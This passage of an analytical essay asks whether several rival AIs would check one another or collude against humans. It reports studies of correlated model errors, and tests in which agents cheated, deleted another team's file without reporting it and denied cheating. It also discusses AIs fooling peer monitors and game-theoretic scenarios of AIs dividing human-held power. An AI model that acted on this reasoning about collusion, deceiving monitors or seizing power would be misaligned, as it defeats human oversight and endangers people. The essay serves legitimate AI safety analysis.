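So at least four companies had models with serious hacking ability at about the same time. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were only months behind the leaders. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) attributes the low cost of AI-assisted attacks partly to "cheap, capable open models", according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

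But models only a few months apart can differ greatly in ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the institute's hardest test, a simulated network called Zero Energy. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. OpenAI was still giving GPT-5.6 Sol to selected security teams in August, and the institute had tested GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November, so the improvement on this one task took only a few months.

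Other tests show a smaller jump. The security company Irregular tested how well GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra could find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 14% for Sol and 63% for Astra on easy challenges, and 17% and 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges at the top level. A rival one generation behind would have been much weaker, but still able to find some flaws.

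The institute had not yet published Zero Energy results for any other company's models, so it is unclear how long rivals would take to match OpenAI's. Public releases are also an imperfect guide, because the gap that matters for a bid for dominance is between each company's strongest systems, including unreleased ones. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, before its release.

A handful of American technology companies own much of the world's supply of AI chips, but no single company has most of the computing power, and China has its own large developers. This fits a world with several AIs of comparable power better than one with hundreds. Developers also depend on competitors and shared suppliers. Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon and Google, which both build their own AI models, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Whoever controlled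 one of these suppliers could weaken several developers at once, even without having the best AI.

Several AIs of comparable power seem likely to exist as long as a round of improvement takes months and the leading developers stay within months of one another. A jump in the speed of AI research or a successful attack by one developer's AI on the others could change this quickly.

### Whether attack is easier than defence

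The offence–defence balance is how much easier it is to attack than to defend at a given level of technology and spending. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein draw on work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who argue that the balance in computer security can change with how much both sides invest. If a system has 100 flaws, all equally easy to find, and the attacker and the defender each find one at random, there is a 99% chance that they find different ones and the attack works. The defender gains the advantage when it has fixed nearly all the flaws. Against an attacker that finds ten, it loses about two times in three if it has fixed 90, but only one time in ten if it has fixed 99.

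Two AIs looking for flaws would probably find many of the same ones, which helps the defender fix flaws the attacker would otherwise use. Cheap AI labour might let defenders get close to fixing every flaw. But the defender has to install each fix everywhere, because an attacker can exploit any place where it is missing.

The Zero Energy results suggest that attack had become very cheap by the end of 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network. It worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to break in, at a median cost of $168, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The medians for GPT-6 Astra were 42.6 hours and $429.

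The models had some advantages that a real attacker would lack. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The institute had also switched off the model's safeguards against misuse, although a misaligned AI might not have any. A break-in also achieves much less than an attack in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's sense, which has to disempower a rival permanently. An AI with backups in several countries could lose a whole data centre and recover. The test shows that the first step of an attack can take less than a day, but not how long the rest would take.

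The attacks that people carried out that autumn were less impressive. On 24 November the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI agents. Martin reports that the agency found the agents worked fast and cheaply but exploited no new kinds of weakness. They were also easy to detect, though later tools may be stealthier. Standard security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks, but many organisations do not follow it, so the average defender is less well protected than the best one.

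Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders for now. According to Martin, Chismon reasons that an attacking AI gets a clear signal when it succeeds, while a defending AI often gets no clear sign that it has made anything safer. A failed attack does the attacker little harm, but a botched fix can shut down the system it was supposed to protect. People therefore have to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, which slows the defence.

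This could put aligned AIs at a disadvantage. An aligned AI that waits for a person to approve each defensive step takes longer to defend itself than a misaligned AI that asks nobody. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume in their main model that both AIs are equally fast, but they mention that alignment might make a system somewhat less capable, and that using separate times for each AI could represent this. People could let aligned AIs defend themselves without approval, but they would give up some of the control that makes misalignment easier to catch.

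AI also helps defenders find and fix flaws faster than ever, according to Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), Martin quotes his figure of more than a thousand fixes in a single month to the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend a "defense head start", in which developers fix weaknesses before any AI is able to attack. OpenAI has tried something similar by offering security teams versions of its models with fewer restrictions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The specialised version responded to 95% of requests for advanced security work, but the version in the programme's other tier responded to only 2%, compared with 1.5% for the standard model. Most of the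 head start therefore went to teams with access to the specialised model.

### When a balance holds but fails as a check

Even if several AIs last and none can dominate, attacks that take few resources could still make the world very dangerous. An AI may need only one successful attack on something people depend on to do enormous harm, whereas ruling over other AIs means overcoming all of their defences and keeping them subdued. In the lag–attack–defence model, a defence protects the AI that builds it, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think a conflict between AIs and humans would require a different kind of model.

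Suppose seven AIs are equally strong and one of them attacks the electricity supply of a large country. The other six identify it, cut off its access to chips and shut it down within two weeks. It never comes close to ruling anyone, but hospitals, water pumps and food distribution lack reliable power for those two weeks, and many people die. The head of the NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years, according to the agency's *Cyber chief* announcement, and attackers could carry these out without seeking dominance.

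An engineered disease could be worse, because the response would depend on slow physical work. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020. Trials and manufacturing took most of the year, and by the time Western countries began mass vaccination in December, Covid had killed well over a million people. Better AIs might shorten the design stage further, but that would save only a few days.

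The threat of retaliation would deter an AI that wanted to survive and keep its resources. It would do much less to deter an AI that expected humans to shut it down anyway, or whose goal was to cause damage. Each additional AI is also another that might attack. If each had an independent 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, three AIs would give a yearly risk of about 3%, and twenty would give about 18%.

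## Whether the AIs would differ enough to fail independently

Several AIs of comparable power could last for decades and still be useless as a check if they all went wrong together. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer a multipolar world, and they support this with a thought experiment that depends on AIs failing independently. Suppose each new AI has a ten percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, there is a ten percent chance that it is aligned. If a large population of AIs survives, about ten percent of them are aligned, so humanity has some powerful advocates. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people could survive as long as "a critical mass" of the AIs is aligned. Even without a critical mass, humans might keep some influence by joining a coalition, as small states sometimes do.

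If each AI has a ten percent chance of being misaligned, we can expect about ten percent of them to be misaligned only if their outcomes are not strongly correlated. The inference relies on the law of large numbers, which is why about a sixth of a hundred dice rolls will be sixes. A hundred photographs of a single roll will all show the same number.

### How much depends on independence

A simple calculation, which is not in their paper, shows how much independence matters. If 20 AIs each have a ten percent chance of being aligned, and those chances are independent, the probability that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 0.88. If instead either all 20 are aligned or none are, the probability is 0.10. Someone who thought these two cases equally likely should put it at about 0.49.

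One aligned AI among 20 equals is hardly a critical mass, though. The chances change quickly if people need more than one:

| Aligned AIs needed, out of 20 | Chance if independent | Chance if all share one fate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 10% |
| 2 | 61% | 10% |
| 3 | 32% | 10% |
| 4 | 13% | 10% |
| 5 | 4% | 10% |
| 10 | under 0.001% | 10% |

Suppose each of 20 AIs has a 10% chance of being aligned, and people need at least five aligned ones. People are then better off if the AIs are either all aligned or all misaligned, because 20 independent AIs would usually include only about two aligned ones. Independence helps far more when alignment normally works. If each AI had a 90% chance of being aligned, 20 independent AIs would almost certainly include an aligned majority, while there would be a 10% chance of having no aligned AI if they were all aligned or all misaligned together.

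Independence makes it more likely that at least one AI is misaligned. If each of 20 AIs has a 90% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is misaligned is 88% if they are independent, but only 10% if they are either all aligned or all misaligned. Variety also makes it more likely that other AIs can oppose a misaligned one. That benefit is worth the added risk when the threat is a slow bid for dominance, but not when it is an engineered disease.

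### Why AIs might go wrong together

The most obvious reason the agents might fail together is that many of them would be copies. A developer can run a huge number of agents on one model, and any flaw that training left in the model is in all of them, whatever jobs they do.

Different companies also train their models on much of the same internet text and then use similar methods to make them useful. One of these methods, reinforcement learning, rewards a model for reaching a desired result. If this teaches one company's model to cheat whenever cheating earns the reward, it may well teach other companies' models to do the same.

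Some models learn from text that other models wrote, so a flaw in one may pass to the next. Outsiders can find it hard to tell which models are connected in this way. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that a Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

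Developers may also share suppliers, so tampering with one widely used dataset could put the same flaw into several developers' models. If every developer tunes its models to pass the same safety tests, the models may all keep whatever problems the tests miss. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) raises a similar concern about alignment techniques. Two techniques that each fail 10% of the time will fail together 1% of the time if their failures are unrelated, but 10% of the time if the same conditions defeat both. The paper recommends favouring research on techniques that fail for different reasons from the leading ones, though its analysis of which techniques share weaknesses is exploratory.

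### Whether AIs make the same mistakes

AIs can differ in at least four ways that matter for a check:

- Ability covers what an AI can do and what it tends to miss.
- Norms are the limits it observes in pursuing its goals, such as whether it will cheat.
- Goals are what it is trying to bring about.
- Loyalty is whose interests and instructions it puts first.

Most research on similarity between models concerns ability. Kim and colleagues gave 71 language models about 14,000 multiple-choice questions and compared their answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, while random guessing among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another set of questions, which usually had more options, the rate among 349 models was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did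 more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for the agreement expected by chance. The correction matters because two good models often agree just by being right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time are both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so 82% agreement doesn't show that they are similar. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models by accuracy, compared each with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that mistakes overlapped more among more capable models.

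Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge the answers of 39 others. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after they allowed for how accurate those models were. An AI that audits another may therefore approve the errors it would have made itself.

Some questions have tempting wrong answers that would mislead independent people too, so it helps to compare the models with humans. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and counted the answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, but fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven.

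Kohli estimates how many independent votes such a panel is worth with a standard formula:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r),

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the answer is about 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above about 2.6. The comparable figures for human annotators ranged from 4.0 to 5.8 across three sets of questions, so the models were much less independent than people. Since the human majority defined the right answer, each shared error was also a case in which the AIs agreed with one another against most humans, although only about the meaning of sentences.

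More recent models appear to be even more alike. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, which makes the three worth about 1.4 independent judges. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two of them are each wrong 8% of the time, both are then wrong on about 5% of questions, so when one is wrong, the other has roughly a 60% chance of being wrong too.

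An AI that wanted to deceive the others could exploit this by first trying a trick on a copy of itself. If the copy noticed nothing, other leading AIs might well miss it too. Weaker models could help as additional watchers. Hossain and colleagues found almost no correlation between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight ones. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones made it equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly below the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. A weak AI may also be unable to stop an attack it notices.

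When AIs fail in the same cases, a weak party can be left without help from any of them. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for a job. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have had no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% had none. Some of those applicants were unsuited to the job, so not all of the agreement was a mistake. Still, the 20 firms gave a rejected applicant far fewer than 20 separate chances, and people looking for a protector among 20 AIs could have the same problem.

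### Similar words are weaker evidence

Models also resemble one another when a question has no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied more than 70 models and report 25 in detail. They asked each model for 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended requests, then used software to score how similar the responses were in meaning. Average similarity between different models ranged from 71% to 82%. When asked for a metaphor about time, most of the models repeatedly compared it to a river. The researchers suggest that shared data or training on AI-written text may explain the similarity, but they could not check because developers keep the details of training secret.

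Much of this similarity comes from answering the same question. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that two responses with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically scored 70% to 72% for similarity. The shared question doesn't explain all of it, since pairs in the original study passed 80% two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Neither study measured how similar people's answers would be, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity.

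When AIs are supposed to check each other, it matters more whether they make the same mistakes than whether they use the same metaphors. Two AIs that write the same slogan might still notice each other's attacks, but they would both miss an attack that exploited a blind spot they shared.

### Whether AIs behave alike

Tests of cheating bear more directly on alignment because they show what a model will do. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from hacking exercises given to five OpenAI and Anthropic models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. All five models cheated without being prompted to. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The models also used similar methods, including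 searching the internet for solutions and attacking systems outside the exercise. Most did not admit cheating when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

A wider test found much larger differences. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests that lists how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

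AI models from different companies cheated at very different rates, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google's models also differed greatly from each other, with Gemini 4 Neon cheating in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

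This is good evidence that leading AIs do not all have the same norms. Even if Flash also cheated in every situation where Astra did, Astra would have behaved properly in about 99% of the cases where Flash cheated. In an ordinary workplace, an honest model would usually be available to check a dishonest one.

But models with different average rates of cheating can still fail together. Astra's rare lapses could all come in situations where every other model cheats too, which is when a check would be most needed. Gray Swan also measured whether each model cheated, not whether it would report another model or try to stop it. A model that recognised the test could behave well during it and misbehave afterwards.

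The differences may not last either. If other developers copy whatever lowered cheating rates at OpenAI and Anthropic, their models will cheat less but also become more alike. Contact between agents can also make them more alike by spreading cheating. Vaid (2026) found in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* that agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst in Gray Swan's test, and if people run them in large numbers because they are cheap, a typical agent will be less honest than the best ones.

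### Which differences a check needs

AIs need a reason to resist a bid for dominance, and different goals can provide one even if none of the AIs is aligned. Two identical copies are rivals if each wants the world's chips for itself, but AIs built by different companies have no such conflict if they both want the world to contain as many chips as possible, no matter who owns them.

Different loyalties can also give AIs a reason to check each other, but only if the AIs are aligned with the people they serve. If two hostile governments each run a copy of the same model and tell it to defend their country, the copies obstruct each other as long as each does what its government wants. But if the model has a hidden goal that overrides its instructions, both copies probably have it, and the governments' rivalry no longer gives them a reason to obstruct each other. A world with dozens of AIs under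 different owners could therefore lose most of its checks at once.

The AIs that resist must also be similar enough to the attacker in overall ability to matter, but have different blind spots, so that they notice what it hopes they will miss. The studies of leading models suggest that this combination is rare. Different norms help in a narrower way. An AI that refuses to cheat or hide evidence can expose one that does, but it helps little if it has no interest in stopping a takeover.

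Protecting humans also requires that enough of the AIs care about human lives or serve people who do. The council Dalrymple hopes for would combine this shared concern with different underlying models. Getting both is hard, because the training methods that give AIs a common concern for people could also give them common flaws.

### Building varied AIs on purpose

In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, the philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that developers should deliberately build varied groups of AIs. Their aim is scientific discovery, where a group that explores many approaches is less likely to get stuck on a bad one. They cite research on stomach ulcers. For decades most researchers blamed excess acid, until a few who had kept working on a bacterial explanation proved it right. A minority can succeed more easily at discovery than at security, because once one member finds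 the answer, the rest can verify it. A lone aligned AI may still lose to the others even if it discovers a takeover.

Singer and Garzino Demo describe three ways to make AIs differ. The simplest is to add randomness to a model's choices. Another is to give copies of a model different perspectives, for instance by telling one to reason as an economist and another as a political theorist. The most thorough is to train models on different data or build them on different architectures. They argue that a single model cannot check itself by playing devil's advocate, because the critic it plays has the same gaps in its training.

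There is little evidence that changing the models' randomness setting or the wording of the prompt would make their failures independent. Kohli's panel remained worth only about two votes when either was changed. Schaeffer and colleagues had more success with creative writing. Asking for a metaphor from a poet known for startling imagery reduced the share of responses with the most common idea from 48% to about 35%, excluding responses that fitted no single idea. However, the number of different ideas did not clearly rise. A prompt also leaves the underlying model unchanged, so a hidden goal could remain whatever perspective the model is assigned.

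Building different models should work better, but models from different companies can still make similar errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 among leading models from different companies, about the same as the 0.40 among three Google models. They could not identify the cause. A preliminary analysis by Goel and colleagues suggests that switching to an alternative architecture called Mamba may not be enough either. These tests mostly compare models trained on similar text in similar ways, so they are weak evidence about an AI built on very different principles.

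Such an AI would probably be expensive and might at first be worse than its rivals at most tasks. Singer and Garzino Demo want to reward AIs for diverging, as science gives extra credit to contrarians who turn out to be right. But companies competing for customers gain by copying whatever works best. A government that wanted AIs to check one another might have to pay for some of this divergence itself, by funding less popular methods or buying from developers that use them.

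## Whether a misaligned AI gains more by siding with humans or with other AIs

AIs with different goals might obstruct one another, but they might also gain more by acting together against people. Whether such a pact would last depends partly on whether the AIs could trust each other to keep it. If we assume for now that they could, and that any group, with or without humans, can make a deal that binds everyone who joins, then the resistance premise depends only on incentives. AIs will oppose a bid for dominance only if they gain more by opposing it than by taking part.

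### The case for siding with humans

An AI that is misaligned with humans is probably misaligned with other AIs too. If one wants the world's computing power for proving theorems and another wants it for simulating the weather, a takeover by either would ruin the other's plans. Each might do better under human rule than under the other AI, since people could at least leave it some computers. Each therefore has a reason to warn people about the other.

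An AI that plans a takeover may grow stronger by waiting, but it will also face more rivals, including the successor its own developer is training to replace it. Suppose it has a 2% chance of defeating humanity today, and would then have an even chance against the only other AI. Its overall chance is 1%. A year later, its chance against humanity has doubled to 4%, but it is now one of six equally strong AIs, so its overall chance has fallen to about 0.7%. Such an AI would do better to attack at once, despite a 99% chance of failure, and its failure would alert everyone. If it were one of only three AIs after a year, its overall chance would have risen to about 1.3%, and it would do better to wait.

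An AI with a 1% chance of winning everything should also prefer a guaranteed 2% of the world's computing power, if it values resources in proportion to their amount. Humans could offer it that share in return for information about its rivals. Stronger AIs might join humans against whichever AI came close to winning, though they would have less reason to intervene against an attack that hurt only humans.

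Humans would have to be willing to make such offers. According to *Beyond Control*, a forum post about work by the legal scholar Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, the two expect that by default humans will want to shut down a misaligned AI, the AI will want to avoid this, and each side will do best by disabling the other first. Threatening the AI with a fine is useless if it already expects to be deleted. A right not to be switched off would help the AI only by taking control away from humans, so Salib and Goldstein prefer economic rights, which let both sides gain from trade. Their article *AI Rights for Human Safety* argues that these gains far exceed the gains from war. But if there are several AIs, they could instead divide up what humans own and then trade with one another.

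### A coalition of partly aligned AIs

The optimists' best argument is that some of the AIs would probably be partly aligned, and that concern for humanity would give them a natural point to rally around. The rest would want unrelated things and could form only an alliance of convenience. A commenter made this argument in reply to *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, an essay by Thane Ruthenis. Ruthenis argues that powerful parties who hate each other still combine to exploit weaker ones, as rival colonial powers did, because they can negotiate with each other more often and more easily than with the weak.

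The partly aligned AIs would not need to agree on much. Suppose one wants people to be safe even if that means confining them, and another wants them to be free even if many die in accidents. Neither would be a good ruler alone, but both want people to survive, and a compromise between them might suit people better than either AI's plan.

Partly aligned AIs could also recruit AIs that care nothing for humans. Suppose there are ten equally strong AIs, any six can defeat the other four, and three are partly aligned. If six of the indifferent AIs combined and shared everything equally, each would get about 17%. The three partly aligned AIs could recruit three indifferent ones by offering them 25% each, leaving a combined 25% for themselves and humanity. They can beat the indifferent AIs' offer of 17% as long as they keep less than half.

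But the AIs left out can offer the recruits more. Three of them could ask for only 5% each, leaving the recruits about 28% each. The partly aligned AIs would have to lower their demands to keep their recruits, so the outcome depends on how little they can accept and still protect people. Keeping eight billion people alive would take a tiny fraction of the solar system's energy and materials but a much larger fraction of the Earth's farmland and fresh water, and AIs would probably bargain over the Earth first.

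The commenter cites the Second World War, in which the democracies formed the core of one alliance and Germany and Japan cooperated only out of necessity. But the winning alliance included the Soviet Union, which had divided Poland with Germany in 1939 and changed sides after Germany invaded it. This supports the idea that a coalition can recruit members who do not share its values. It is weaker evidence that the side with better values will attract more members, since the Soviet Union switched because of the invasion.

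The commenter also disputed the colonial comparison, arguing that European powers fought one another for territory and that some Native nations gained by choosing the right ally. When Ruthenis asked how often the colonised ended up better off, the commenter conceded that they generally did not, but said outcomes varied greatly.

### Brin's proposal to reward AIs for exposing each other

David Brin, a science fiction writer with a doctorate in physics, wants to create these incentives on purpose. Brin (2023), in *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, objects to three common pictures of future AI: a corporation's slave, a shapeless program that spreads everywhere, and a single machine that rules the world. He thinks all three lead to disaster, because none contains separate individuals that anyone could hold responsible. His alternative has three parts:

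1. The most powerful AIs would have incentives to become distinct individuals, since a government or company that controlled all of them could prevent any rivalry.
2. An AI that exposed a rival's faults would earn a reward, such as memory, processing power or access to resources in the physical world.
3. AIs that became more capable and behaved well could reproduce, by splitting or combining into new AIs small enough to keep the competition fair.

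Brin's evidence comes from markets, democracy, science, courts and sport, where people compete under rules and catch one another's mistakes. In *The future is not determined by AI's capabilities* (2026) he calls such competition the only method that ever tamed human predators. A reader of his blog worried that competition would start an arms race among AIs without rules and referees, and Brin agreed. He expects some AIs to cheat, but hopes more intelligent ones will see the benefits of fair competition and find better ways to preserve it.

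According to Techstrong TV's *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026), Brin would also require a unique digital licence for every agent and use "white hat" AIs to fight dangerous ones. In a May 2026 update to his book *AIlien Minds*, he argues against relying on confinement, because only AIs that escape from sealed computers survive to produce successors.

The reward needed to persuade an AI to inform on a conspiracy depends on what the conspiracy offers it. Suppose two AIs have a 10% chance of taking over the world and would share it equally. Each can expect 5% of everything, so a reward worth 0.1% would not tempt either of them. If the same plot needed a thousand AIs, each could expect only 0.01%, and the same reward would be worth ten times as much as staying loyal. Brin's method should therefore work better against large conspiracies than against pacts between a few powerful AIs, but those pacts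 are the biggest threat to the resistance premise.

Humans must also control enough resources to provide the reward and be able to tell true accusations from false ones. Like Karnofsky's eight-year-old, they might not know which AI to believe, and an AI could then earn rewards by framing an honest rival.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and its president, Nate Soares, reject the whole approach. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes it as building AIs that don't want good things for people and hoping that a clever arrangement of them will benefit people anyway. They add that humanity would have to get the arrangement right the first time. Brin's examples all developed through long trial and error. Stock exchanges have tightened their rules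 after frauds and crashes, but if a conspiracy of AIs succeeded once, there might be nobody left who could change the rules.

### Why two rivals might both prefer to remove humans

Yudkowsky expects many AIs with different goals to cooperate with each other and leave humans out. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) discusses this worry in response to *Gaming the Future*, a Foresight Institute book expressing the hope that a variety of AIs will reproduce the checks and balances of the American constitution. The AIs might restrain one another in that way and still treat humans as an unchecked government treats its citizens.

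His argument, which he developed with others in a forum debate, depends on how opposed two AIs are. Suppose two AIs each value controlling the future at 1, and humans will shut both down unless the AIs cooperate. If they cooperate, they can remove the humans and toss a coin for control of the future. The table gives the first AI's payoff and then the second's. In one case their goals are unrelated, and in the other they are exact opposites, as when one wants as many paperclips as possible and the other as few as possible.

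| Outcome | Unrelated goals | Exactly opposed goals |
|---|---|---|
| First AI controls the future | 1, 0 | 1, −1 |
| Second AI controls the future | 0, 1 | −1, 1 |
| Humans shut both down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Average from the coin toss | ½, ½ | 0, 0 |

A game is constant-sum if the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, so one player can gain only what the other loses. The game with exactly opposed goals is constant-sum because the total is always 0. For each AI, the coin toss is worth no more than being shut down, so an AI would want to cooperate only if its chance of winning were above one half. Both chances cannot be above one half, so at least one AI has no reason to cooperate.

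The game with unrelated goals is not constant-sum, because the payoffs add up to 1 if either AI wins and to 0 if humans shut both down. Each AI gets ½ on average from the coin toss, and even a 1% chance of winning would be better than the 0 it gets from being shut down. Each would still prefer to win outright, but neither does worse if the other wins than if both lose.

*Could a company overpower nations?* describes a possible case in which the AIs that run the American and Chinese militaries have different misaligned goals but work together to disempower both governments, as happens in *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast. A war between the two countries could destroy both AIs, while a joint takeover would give each a share of the world or a chance of ruling it.

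Developers could try to prevent this by giving AIs exactly opposed goals. One of Yudkowsky's critics thinks this would be easy, since an engineer can reverse a training objective by changing its sign. Yudkowsky answers that it would take far more control over an AI's goals than current training provides. An AI trained on the original reward might not end up with the goals its developers wanted, and for the same reason, an AI trained on the reversed reward might not end up with the opposite goals. Exactly opposed goals would also be dangerous, because if the first AI valued human lives, the second would want to end them.

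An AI might also hesitate to rob humans for fear that its AI partner would rob it next. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, replies that AIs could respect one another's property without respecting anyone else's. If a deal between AIs is binding, each is safe from its partner, so neither has to worry about the precedent set by robbing humans.

### Humans as one half of a winning pair

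The critic replied that the coin toss leaves out other possible alliances. In the critic's view, a conflict over the future would almost certainly have a winner, so mutual ruin hardly matters. There are three contestants, the two AIs and humanity, and any two might defeat the third. The first AI gets ½ on average whether it removes humans and tosses a coin with the second AI or removes the second AI and tosses a coin with humans, so on these payoffs it has no reason to prefer the other AI as a partner.

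Humans could improve their offer by asking for only a tenth of the future, which would give the first AI nine tenths if it sided with them. The second AI could then ask for only a twentieth, and humans could respond by offering the second AI more than that. The bidding could go on indefinitely because no division is safe from every rival offer. To be safe, a division would have to give each pair of contestants the whole future between them. Adding up the three pairs counts each contestant twice, so the three shares would have to total one and a half times what exists.

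If the first deal a misaligned AI makes is binding, the other side can't win it over later with a better offer. Ruthenis's point about negotiation matters here, because two AIs might reach an agreement before a human committee could meet. Humans could also drive the AIs together by threatening to shut down every misaligned one, as in Yudkowsky's version of the game. Humans would have a better chance of getting an AI to side with them if they made separate offers to some of the AIs.

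Even if humans negotiate well, they may be a more tempting target than another AI, because they could own a great deal and be able to defend little of it. Today people own nearly all the land, factories and power stations, and they could remain the legal owners long after AIs had taken over most of the work of running and defending them. Two AIs working together could then seize much of this property at little risk, while a war between them would harm even the winner.

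The answer also depends on whether an AI values each additional resource less than the one before, as people usually do with money. Suppose an AI's satisfaction is the square root of its share of all resources. If it ruled alone, leaving humans 1% would reduce its satisfaction by only about 0.5%, so it would need very little reason to spare them. It would also get more satisfaction from a guaranteed half (about 0.71) than from a coin toss for everything (0.5 on average), so AIs like this would also be better partners for one another.

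### How much a small share of power could be worth

Humans might have only a few percent of the world's power and still decide which AI wins. Suppose, to use an example that isn't from the forum debates, that power adds up to 100 and any coalition with more than 50 can impose its will on the rest.

The Shapley value measures each party's influence in such a contest. If the parties join a coalition one at a time, one party's arrival will first give it a majority, and which party that is can depend on the order in which they join. A party's Shapley value is the proportion of all possible orders in which its arrival gives the coalition a majority.

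| Power of each AI | Power of humans | What makes a majority | Humans' Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 and 48 | 3 | Any two parties | One third |
| 55 and 43 | 2 | The stronger AI alone | Zero |
| 24, 24, 24 and 24 | 4 | Any three parties | One fifth |
| 19, 19, 19, 19 and 19 | 5 | Any three AIs | Zero |

In the first case, neither AI has a majority alone, but any two parties have one together. If the parties join a coalition one at a time, the second to join always gives it a majority, and each party is second in two of the six possible orders. Humans therefore have as much influence with 3% of the power as either AI has with nearly half. In the second case, the stronger AI has a majority alone, so the weaker AI has no more influence with 43% of the power than humans have with 2%.

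If four AIs each have 24% of the total strength and humans have 4%, two AIs have 48% together, and humans can give them a majority, with 52%. Humans are then as influential as any AI. If five AIs each have 19% and humans have 5%, two AIs and humans together have only 43%, while three AIs have 57% without humans. Humans then have no influence, even though their share is larger than in the first case.

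This can happen under real voting rules. From 1958 to 1972, Luxembourg had one of the 17 votes in the Council of the European Economic Community, where a proposal from the Commission needed 12 votes to pass. Luxembourg's vote could never change the result, because the other five members each had two or four votes and so no group of them could have exactly 11.

When humans do hold the balance, an AI may want to protect them even if it does not care about them. In the first case, if an attack wiped out the humans and their 3% of the power, the stronger AI would have 49 of the remaining 97, a majority, and could overpower the weaker one. So the weaker AI should resist such an attack. But if the AIs could take over the humans' power instead of destroying it, the stronger could take 1 and the weaker 2, leaving each with 50. They could then eliminate humans without either gaining a majority, just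 as Prussia, Russia and Austria divided Poland without upsetting the balance among themselves.

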